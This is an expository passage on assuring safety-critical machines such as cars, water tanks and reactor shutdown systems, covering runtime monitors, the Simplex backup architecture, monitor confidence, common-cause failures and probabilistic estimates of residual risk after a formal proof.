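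Astronomers still predict eclipses very well, so the regress need not do much harm. The harm depends on whether each new assumption is better supported or easier to check than the one it replaces. For example, the assumption that the brakes always reach 7.6 m/s² covers every road. Tests can reduce it to the assumptions that the brakes do so on dry roads above 3 °C and that the car is on such a road. The car can check the second assumption as it drives, if its thermometer and rain sensor work, and a mechanic can test those in a few minutes.

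The regress of checks is harmful when a check relies on the assumption it is meant to support. If an engineer checks a braking model against a simulator that uses the same friction formula, the two will agree about braking on ice even if the formula is wrong there. Repeating the comparison would not reveal the error, but one braking test on a real icy road might.

It is also harmful when an opponent chooses the conditions, such as by pointing a laser at the car's camera. Then q has no stable value for the engineer to estimate, so either the proof has to cover the attack or the designers have to make the attack impossible.

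## Monitoring assumptions during operation

A runtime monitor is a program that checks an assumption while the car is driving. It only has to determine whether the assumption holds now, whereas tests before deployment have to show that it will hold on every future journey. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such monitors because design work cannot guarantee that a machine will encounter only the behaviours its designers anticipated. Monitors can also detect changes that happen after the tests. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until an update to the processor's driver leaves the program with too little memory. Because models can become outdated in this way, they recommend stating important assumptions explicitly, monitoring them and tracking their versions.

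An alarm only shows that the theorem may no longer apply. To keep the machine safe, a fallback has to take over, and it must be safe without the assumption that failed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has 37.8 m of visible road ahead, which is enough to stop in if its brakes reach 7.2 m/s². It then drives onto ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². Emergency braking won't work as a fallback because it relies on the grip that the car has lost. Slowing to 8.2 m/s would restore the guarantee, since the car can stop from that speed within 37.8 m even on ice. But slowing to that speed takes 166 m on ice, compared with 23 m on a dry road, so the monitor needs to warn of ice before the car reaches it.

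### A simple backup for an untrusted controller

Many systems with a fallback use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup before the state becomes dangerous.

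Suppose an untrusted program drives the car, the monitor checks it every 0.1 s, and the backup brakes at 7.2 m/s². From 20 m/s, the backup needs 27.8 m to stop. The monitor must switch to the backup before the gap shrinks to 27.8 m, because the program might accelerate before the next check. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could travel 2.0 m in 0.1 s and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs another 28.6 m to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the backup if the gap is less than 30.6 m. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted program works, because it covers everything the program could make the car do between checks.

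Stopping is not always safe. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep balanced upright. Their monitor uses the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup is certain to restore the balance. Their method finds only part of this region, which makes the monitor conservative. They also tested a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They did not have equations covering every danger it might meet, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit its speed and how close it gets to obstacles.

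Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network under Linux and put the monitor and backup in a separate part of the same computer. The separation protects the backup from crashes and break-ins on the Linux side, and the monitor can also switch to the backup if the network responds too late. In both experiments, the backup prevented faults in the neural network from causing failures. This is good evidence that the arrangement works on real hardware, but tests on two laboratory machines provide little information about how often it would fail over years of use. *SOTER* (2018) reported tests on real drones, and *GURU* (2026) cites work that extends the method to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

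The monitor also has to decide when to return control. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it may do so once the system is safe and stable again. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to use different thresholds, so that the car switches to the backup when the gap falls to 30.6 m but switches back only when the gap exceeds, say, 40 m.

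### Deriving a monitor from the verified model

Simplex protects against a bad controller, but it still relies on the model of the car. If the brakes reach only 5 m/s², the monitor will switch to the backup on time, but the car will still hit the obstacle at roughly 10 m/s. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that also checks the model.

Their main example is a tank that must never overflow. It contains x litres and can hold m. A controller runs at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank is filling. The flow must be at least −1 litre per second and at most (m − x)/ε. Until the controller runs again, the amount of water changes at the rate f. The safety theorem is that the amount always stays between 0 and m. It can't exceed m because the controller can add at most m − x litres in ε seconds, which is the room left in the tank.

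This theorem is about every run of the model. A monitor needs the answer to a different question, which is whether at least one run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the latest ones. Mitsch and Platzer write this as a logical formula and give it to a theorem prover. The prover replaces the repeated control cycle with a single one, turns the controller's rule into an inequality and solves the equation for the amount of water. It cannot finish the proof, because some measurements would not fit the model. The conditions that remain unproved become the monitor. With a plus sign for the latest values and t⁺ for the time since the controller last ran, they are

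−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

In each cycle, the computer checks the measurements against these conditions. If they all hold, the proof is complete for that cycle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which studies the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime.

For example, suppose a 100-litre tank contains 99 litres and the controller runs every two seconds, so the largest flow it may choose is 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 99.8 litres two seconds later. A reading of 99.9 sets off the alarm, even though the tank has not overflowed. A monitor that checked only for overflow would react too late, because the controller cannot undo a spill. A program that sorts a list can wait to check its result, because it can start again if the result is wrong.

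The main theorem about the monitor is that if the system starts in a state the safety proof allows, and every consecutive pair of measurements satisfies the conditions, then the latest measured state is safe. This holds because each pair of measurements fits some run of the model, and these runs join end to end into a single run from the start to the present. The safety theorem covers every such run.

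This guarantee holds only up to the latest measurement. To cover the next cycle, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next measurement if the real flow differs from the model by up to a stated amount. If the flow might be 0.05 litres per second higher than commanded, the controller of the 99-litre tank may command at most 0.45 litres per second. The engineer has to supply this bound, and no guarantee about the next cycle is possible without one.

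A third monitor, the controller monitor, checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any forbidden command with a verified one. In a simulation, it stopped an excessive inflow after four seconds. At 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 litres per second began. The controller monitor did not react, because the commands were correct, but the model monitor detected the disturbance at the next check, two seconds later. The tank did not overflow, partly because the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to correct.

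The method also works for larger models. The prover derived controller monitors for cruise control, speed limits and an obstacle-avoiding robot in 2 to 24 seconds each. The largest monitor contained 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a computer can evaluate quickly. But the monitors are formulas over exact real numbers, so they are not obviously executable, as *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic for the calculations, which makes the monitor slightly stricter, and they say that a verified translation into code remains to be done.

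### Noisy sensors and slow drift

Real sensor readings would not satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor that checked for exact equality would raise an alarm almost constantly. The remedy is to add sensor errors and disturbances to the model, prove that the larger model is safe, and derive the monitor from it. The new monitor accepts the readings if some true values within the allowed errors could have produced them.

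*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows that a monitor comparing only consecutive sensor readings can miss slow changes. In the paper's example, an aircraft must avoid another whose speed the model treats as constant, and the speed sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 units. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by 0.2, so the monitor accepts any change up to that size. The other aircraft could speed up a little at every step without causing an alarm.

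They solve this by keeping a running range of the speeds that fit all the readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72. The first allows speeds from 0.40 to 0.60, and the second narrows this to 0.50 to 0.60. The third requires at least 0.62, so no constant speed fits all three and the monitor raises the alarm. The simpler monitor would have accepted these readings because consecutive ones differ by only 0.10 and 0.12. Both monitors assume that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer leave broken sensors to separate software that compares several sensors and corrects outliers.

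Some quantities can be measured only when it is too late to act. A car can estimate its brakes' grip by comparing the deceleration it commanded with the change in its speed, but only after it has started braking. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always recover from a wrong command, because it replaces the command before it takes physical effect. When the real system departs from the model, they prove recovery only if the fallback acts at the moment the departure begins. A monitor that relies on periodic measurements detects the departure later, so the system needs enough safety margin to cover the delay.

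### Choosing assumptions that a machine can check

ModelPlex starts from a finished model and derives what to check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) proposes considering the monitor earlier, while designing the system. It recommends looking for assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the specification and that the system can check efficiently as it runs. If a person shares control, the assumptions should also be understandable, so that the system can explain why it may be unable to keep its guarantee.

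Ideally, these assumptions would be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee applied in more situations. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to choose stronger ones because they are easier to check. For example, a car can't measure a road's grip without braking, so it might instead check the condition described earlier, a dry road above 3 °C. As a result, the car will slow down on many cold, dry roads where its brakes would have worked well.

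The replacement also has to imply the original assumption, or the monitor could miss a violation. For example, a warm, dry road would pass the check even if it had oil on it. At the time, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases, and they wrote that making the method practical would take more research.

### Combining uncertain monitors

A monitor often cannot determine for certain whether an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore have each monitor output a probability. They combine these probabilities into one estimate of the chance that the verified guarantee applies at that moment.

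The first step is to verify the system and express its assumptions as a logical formula that is sufficient for safety. This formula might be "A₁ and A₂", or "A₁, and either A₂ or A₃" if either of two sensors is enough.

Ruchkin and colleagues then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. A monitor is well calibrated if the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.8, and similarly for every other value. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the monitor's output and the observed frequency. They also measure the largest overestimate, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. To reduce these errors, they use Platt scaling, which converts an output m into its log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), multiplies this by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. They choose the constants to fit recorded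 data, and can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence.

Finally, they compare five methods for combining the two monitors' reports into one for "A₁ and A₂". The product multiplies the reports, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The power product squares that result to be more cautious, giving 0.52. A weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose reports vary less, but it can still give 0.5 when one monitor reports 1 and the other reports 0, although one assumption has almost certainly failed. Logistic regression and sequential Bayesian estimation use data from running both monitors together to learn how to combine their reports.

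Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the product's calibration error. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two monitors' largest calibration errors, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their reports. Unless the monitors are very badly calibrated, the expected error of the product is at most

s₁s₂ + c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂.

If both calibration errors are 0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.2, this limit is about 0.14. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is always at least 0.5, so that limit is practically useless.

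The proof covers only two assumptions and depends on three conditions. Each monitor's report must contain all the relevant information about its assumption, and knowing the combined figure must not make either report more variable. The two assumptions must be independent once the combined figure is known. Ruchkin and colleagues consider independence a cautious simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure.

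The effect of a shared cause of failure depends on whether the system needs just one of its components or all of them. Suppose two cameras each work 90% of the time, and the car needs at least one of them. If they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time, but if they always fail together, for example because of fog, the figure is 90%. If the car needs both cameras, assuming independence gives 81% when the true figure is 90%, so the error is on the safe side. A wrong assumption of independence is therefore most dangerous for redundant sensors.

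A further theorem limits the error when the combined figure is used to predict safety. Let e₁ be an upper bound on the probability that a run is safe if the model cannot produce it, e₂ the same bound for modelled runs that violate the assumptions, and e₃ the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions. The monitor's expected calibration error for safety is then at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first two terms are needed because a system can stay safe by luck after its assumptions fail, in which case the monitor underestimates the probability of safety. They do not affect the limit on how far it can overestimate that probability, because verification guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

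### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. The first was a car that was too weak to drive straight up a hill and had to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. It had to reach the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors, and the other was that it moved as the model predicted on the gentler of two possible hills. The researchers collected 196,449 samples from 2,002 runs.

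The second study was of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. The vehicle had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. Verification had succeeded only for certain distances and headings, so the first assumption was that the vehicle's distance and heading were among them. The second assumption was that the vehicle moved as modelled. In about a third of the runs, a fin could jam and violate this assumption. The study had 3,880 samples from 194 runs.

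The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen safe case higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking score | Underwater: calibration error | Underwater: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
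| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.784 | 0.239 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone, but calibration results were less consistent. The product roughly halved the car's calibration error, while for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better calibrated than the first monitor alone. Logistic regression did well in both studies, but it needs data from both monitors together, so engineers can't develop the monitors separately.

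The product was also overconfident. In both studies, it overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst range of reports. Increasing the penalty for overconfidence stopped the underwater monitor from overestimating safety in any range, but raised its calibration error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the overconfidence barely changed, because the second monitor became more cautious on average but less so when it was most confident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that such monitors may be more useful for early warnings than for final decisions about safety.

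The monitors' calibration and test data were two halves of the same simulated dataset, so fins jammed equally often in both. If fins jam more often at sea than in the simulator, the reported probabilities could be wrong even though the monitors passed this test.

### False alarms

Some alarms correctly detect a failed assumption but are unnecessary for safety. When the assumptions failed in these two studies, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%.

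Other alarms are false, and even a very accurate monitor raises many of them if it checks often. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will raise one about every 2.8 hours. If the assumption really fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 360 false alarms for every true one. A driver might well switch off such a monitor, and if its fallback is hard braking, each false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

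Requiring several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but each extra reading delays the response. At 20 m/s, waiting for five more readings uses up 10 m of the gap. It is often better for the car to slow down a little when the readings are inconclusive and save the full fallback for stronger evidence.

### Shared blind spots and backups that fail

A monitor derived from a model checks only the quantities in that model, but it may still detect the effects of something the model omits. If a parked van starts rolling towards the car, the gap shrinks faster than the model predicts, and the monitor can raise the alarm even though nobody anticipated this case. If the camera fails to detect a pedestrian, however, its readings are consistent with an empty road, so the monitor detects no violation. Similarly, the blinded detectors in quantum cryptography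 gave readings consistent with there being no eavesdropper.

A second copy of the same software would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design errors and to faults that affect several components at once. It recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. *GURU* cites similar experience in the nuclear industry, where the main concern about simultaneous failures in digital control systems is software faults shared by identical copies. Different designs reduce the problem, but their designers may still share a mistaken belief about the world, for example that nothing ever crosses a particular road.

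The backup also relies on assumptions. The pendulum's region of attraction is calculated from a model of the pendulum, so if someone attaches a heavier rod, the backup may be unable to recover from states inside that region. The water tank's fallback is to drain the tank. If the outlet jams, the water level stops matching the model and the monitor correctly raises the alarm, but draining the tank depends on that same outlet. An overflow pipe near the top of the tank would be a better last resort, because it needs no valve, sensor or computer. It would still have to be wide enough for the largest possible inflow, and someone would have to keep it clear.

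## Calculating confidence in the deployed system

Tests, monitors and backups make failure less likely but don't rule it out. A manufacturer deciding whether to sell the car needs a rough estimate of the remaining chance. The theorem contains no probabilities, so the estimate has to be based on how likely its assumptions are to hold.

### What remains after the proof

Let F be the event that the deployed system violates its specification. Let A be the statement that the proof is sound and all its assumptions hold, including any that nobody wrote down. Since A is either true or false,

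P(F) = P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A).

If A is true, the theorem applies and F can't happen, so the first term is zero. That leaves

P(F) = P(F given not A) × P(not A).

An engineer who is 98% confident in A can therefore put the chance of failure at no more than 2%. If one in ten violations of A leads to a failure, the chance is 0.2%. All of this risk comes from cases that the theorem excludes. A proof that relies on weaker assumptions can reduce it, because those assumptions are more likely to hold.

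Many safety claims allow a small failure rate, and then the first term isn't zero. Bloomfield (2024), who works on the safety of nuclear software, gives a version of the sum for this case. Suppose a reactor's shutdown system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and assessors are 99% confident that it meets this target. If it might fail every time when they are wrong, the expected failure rate could be as high as

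0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

which is about 100 times the target. Raising their confidence to 99.9% would reduce this to 0.0011. They would gain more by showing that the system fails at most once in 100 demands even if it misses the target, because that brings the figure down to 0.0002.

### Ten assumptions, each 99% likely

Suppose a proof needs ten assumptions, and engineers consider each one 99% likely to hold. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the ten individual chances, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so all ten hold with probability at least 90%. This rule, called the union bound, is valid however the assumptions depend on one another. The probability that all ten hold is lowest, at exactly 90%, when no two fail at the same time. If the assumptions are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If they always fail together, perhaps because icy nights cause every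 failure, it is 99%.

| Assumptions, each 99% likely | Dependence unknown | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | At least 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | No useful bound | 36.6% | 99% |

Treating ten assumptions as independent raises the calculated confidence by only 0.4 percentage points over the union bound, which hardly justifies the risk that they aren't independent. For the union bound to give 99% confidence with 100 assumptions, the engineers would have to be 99.99% sure of each one.

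The car may be much safer than these figures suggest, because a failed assumption often does no harm. If one in 50 cases where an assumption failed led to a crash, a 10% chance of such a case would mean a 0.2% chance of a crash. But the one-in-50 figure can't be derived from the proof, and an attacker who chooses which assumption to break can make it much higher.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to add up doubts or multiply confidences in this way at every level of a safety argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because the final figure is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument is built.

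Both methods work for assumptions that must all hold, but not for combining two pieces of evidence for the same claim. For example, testing might give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, while analysis of its code gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by their confidence that the two methods are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which seems too low because testing alone gave 95%. If the methods overlap, the engineers still have the test results. Their overall confidence should therefore be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

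### A rare event or a wrong model

"99% likely" can mean that ice weakens the brakes in one stop out of 100, or that there is a 1% chance that the engineers' braking model is wrong for every stop the car makes. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. In their coin example, nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they know about it, but someone unsure whether a coin is fair can find out by tossing it many times.

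For a single stop, both kinds give a 1% chance that the assumption fails. Over 1,000 separate stops, the first kind leads to about ten violations, and at least one is almost certain. The second gives a 99% chance that no stop violates the assumption and a 1% chance that all 1,000 stops violate it.

The remedies also differ. A few well-chosen measurements may settle whether the model is wrong, but they won't make ice rarer, so the car has to slow down or leave a larger gap. A cryptographic conjecture involves only the kind of uncertainty we have about the model, because it is either true or false for every user. Someone who treats a 1% doubt about it as a 1% loss rate will be badly unprepared if it is false.

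### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby used this distinction to analyse pairs of safety systems. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, which is too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults. Instead, it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

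If both systems were complex, engineers couldn't multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail on the same demand. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system fails on 10% of the difficult ones and never on the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on difficult demands are independent, both fail on 1% of those demands, or one in 10,000 of all demands. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million.

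Littlewood and Rushby instead ask how likely it is that the simple system is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a demand, and q the chance that the simple one is imperfect. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the chance of failure on a demand is at most

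p × q.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, the bound is 1/100,000.

This multiplication is valid because perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If assessors know p and q, seeing the complex system fail on a demand doesn't change the probability they should assign to the simple system being perfect. But the failure does make it more likely that the demand was difficult, which is why the failure rates of two complex systems can't be multiplied.

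A machine-checked proof can make perfection more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software, though they admit that nobody had experience of estimating q. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of earlier, similar systems, which helps if the new system really is similar.

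Dependence returns because assessors don't know p and q. If the complex system fails a test, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and that the backup's designers did too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone understood the requirements, in which case p is 0.0001 and q is 0.001. Otherwise p is 0.01 and q is 0.1. Multiplying the average values of p and q gives about 0.000012, but the average of their product is about 0.0001, about eight times as large. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, discusses this dependence between an assessor's beliefs about p and q.

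Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to account for the chance of a problem common to both systems, which gives a bound of roughly C + p × q. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, a limit that British nuclear assessors already used for shared causes of failure. With the earlier values of p and q, the bound is then two in 100,000. Reducing both p and q to one in 10,000 would make their product a thousand times smaller, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

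A shared cause can defeat a backup, as happened on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps produced the right commands but could no longer send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy affected both the computers and the warning system.

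The product rule also applies to a complex controller with a simple monitor, if engineers add a term for shared parts such as sensors. But it covers only missed failures, and false alarms can be as dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor treated as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics. The monitor had met its specification, so proving it correct would not have helped.

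### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

A very small estimate of risk can be much smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it does, the basic sum gives

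0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is now about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same calculation applies when a report concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, as a safety proof does.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, in its model of the particular case, and in its calculations. Their example of a wrong model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A machine-checked proof greatly reduces the chance of a calculation error, but it would not have corrected the designers' omission.

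To estimate how often published arguments are flawed, they cite research on retractions in medical journals. About six papers in 100,000 had been retracted, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions are rather different from errors in safety analyses, and they exclude flaws that nobody noticed or that didn't justify withdrawing a paper.

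Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

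The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be alive to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

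*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number as an estimate of the actual risk. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability. Instead, the two physicists argued in sequence that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that stable ones would probably lose their charge, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the dangerous kinds that remained. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because a later argument can still hold if an earlier one fails.

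Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. They also allow for the chance that their own reasoning is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average would be about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's estimate.

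The weak point of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate for a collider. A flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger, so an estimate of one in 1,000 may be far too high. Engineers can make a better estimate for cars, because they can count how often cars crash on ice or after a sensor fails. The calculation is therefore more useful for brakes than for the global catastrophes Ord and colleagues designed it for.

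### Tests that share a hidden fault

The same problem limits how much confidence repeating a test can give. The main engineering example in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) is a test for prime numbers, which many cryptographic systems need. The Rabin–Miller test always accepts a prime, and each round rejects a composite number with a probability of at least 3/4. After k rounds, the chance of accepting a composite number is at most 4⁻ᵏ. With 64 rounds, this bound is 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target.

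This calculation assumes that the computer runs the test correctly. But radiation can flip a bit in memory, and one wrong bit in the program might make it accept every number. From Google's data on memory faults, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a particular bit has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁹ of flipping in any second. If the program stays in memory for a month, the chance r that the critical bit has flipped is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. The chance of accepting a composite number is then

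4⁻ᵏ(1 − r) + r,

which is never less than r. After about 21 rounds, 4⁻ᵏ is already smaller than r, so further rounds hardly help. The actual error rate is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target, although the theorem about the test is true.

According to Gunn and colleagues, memory that detects and corrects flipped bits reduces the error rate to almost exactly 2⁻¹²⁸. Their calculation assumes a single critical bit and independent flips, and it ignores other faults, such as bugs in the program. The result is a good reason to distrust a claim of 2⁻¹²⁸, but a risk of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ is still negligible for most purposes, such as protecting a bank account.

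When a shared fault is more common, additional agreement can reduce confidence. Gunn and colleagues consider witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. They assume that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. The probability of guilt is about 94% after three witnesses agree, but falls to about 59% after ten agree. Witnesses at a fair line-up make mistakes often enough that ten are unlikely to agree, so a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation.

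Software tests can have the same problem. IronFleet's build tool reported no errors when the prover crashed, so 1,000 runs on a false theorem would all have been recorded as successes. Engineers can check for this by occasionally giving the tool a program they know is wrong and seeing whether it reports an error.

### What failure-free operation adds

Aircraft makers usually have to show that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another n hours without failing.

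But engineers usually know something else, because they have examined the design and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 95% confidence that the software has no faults. The assessors then consider every probability distribution that fits those beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

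Suppose assessors have that 95% confidence, and the software runs for n hours without failing. They want to know how likely it is to run for another 10n. If it does have faults, let u be the chance that it gets through n hours. Its chance of getting through all 11n hours is then u¹¹. By Bayes' rule, the chance that software which has survived the first n hours survives the next 10n is

(0.95 + 0.05u¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05u).

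The assessors don't know u, so they use the value that makes this smallest, about 0.78, which gives 96.4%. If u were much lower, the faults would probably have shown up in the tests, and if it were almost 1, the software would probably get through the next 10n hours as well.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this factor of ten to make certification practical. After 10,000 hours of testing, the makers can have confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those hours then support confidence in the next, longer period. Koopman, one of the critics of the following-distance rule for cars, objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the approach sound when there is good reason for the initial confidence. They accept that the first passengers face a greater risk than later ones, but argue that this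 is ethical if the early risk is tolerable.

The result depends mostly on the initial 95% confidence. Before running any tests, the assessors could already have claimed at least a 95% chance of surviving any period, because software with no faults never fails. The tests raised this to only 96.4%. If their initial confidence had been 50%, the same tests would have given just 60%. A formal proof can therefore contribute a lot by justifying higher initial confidence, but the assessors have to judge how much higher, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A worst-case failure probability of 3.6% is also still high if the failure is a plane crash.

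The usual calculation also assumes that test runs are independent. Salako and Zhao show that if we doubt this assumption, a long series of successes can reduce confidence. In their model, one failure can make the next more likely. At the extreme, each run repeats the previous result, so a million successes provide no more evidence than one. As the successes continue, this explanation can become more probable relative to the hypothesis that the runs are independent and the software has a small but nonzero failure rate. They even found situations in which software with a few failures deserved more confidence than software with none.

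### Looking for doubts

All the methods so far need someone to estimate probabilities. An assurance case instead sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe, so that other people can challenge them. Its argument divides a main claim, such as "this car will not hit a stationary obstacle", into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. In such a case, a formal proof is one piece of evidence for a claim such as "this source code satisfies this specification". Other parts of the case have to show that the specification is the right one, that the proof tool is reliable, and that the compiled program behaves like the source code.

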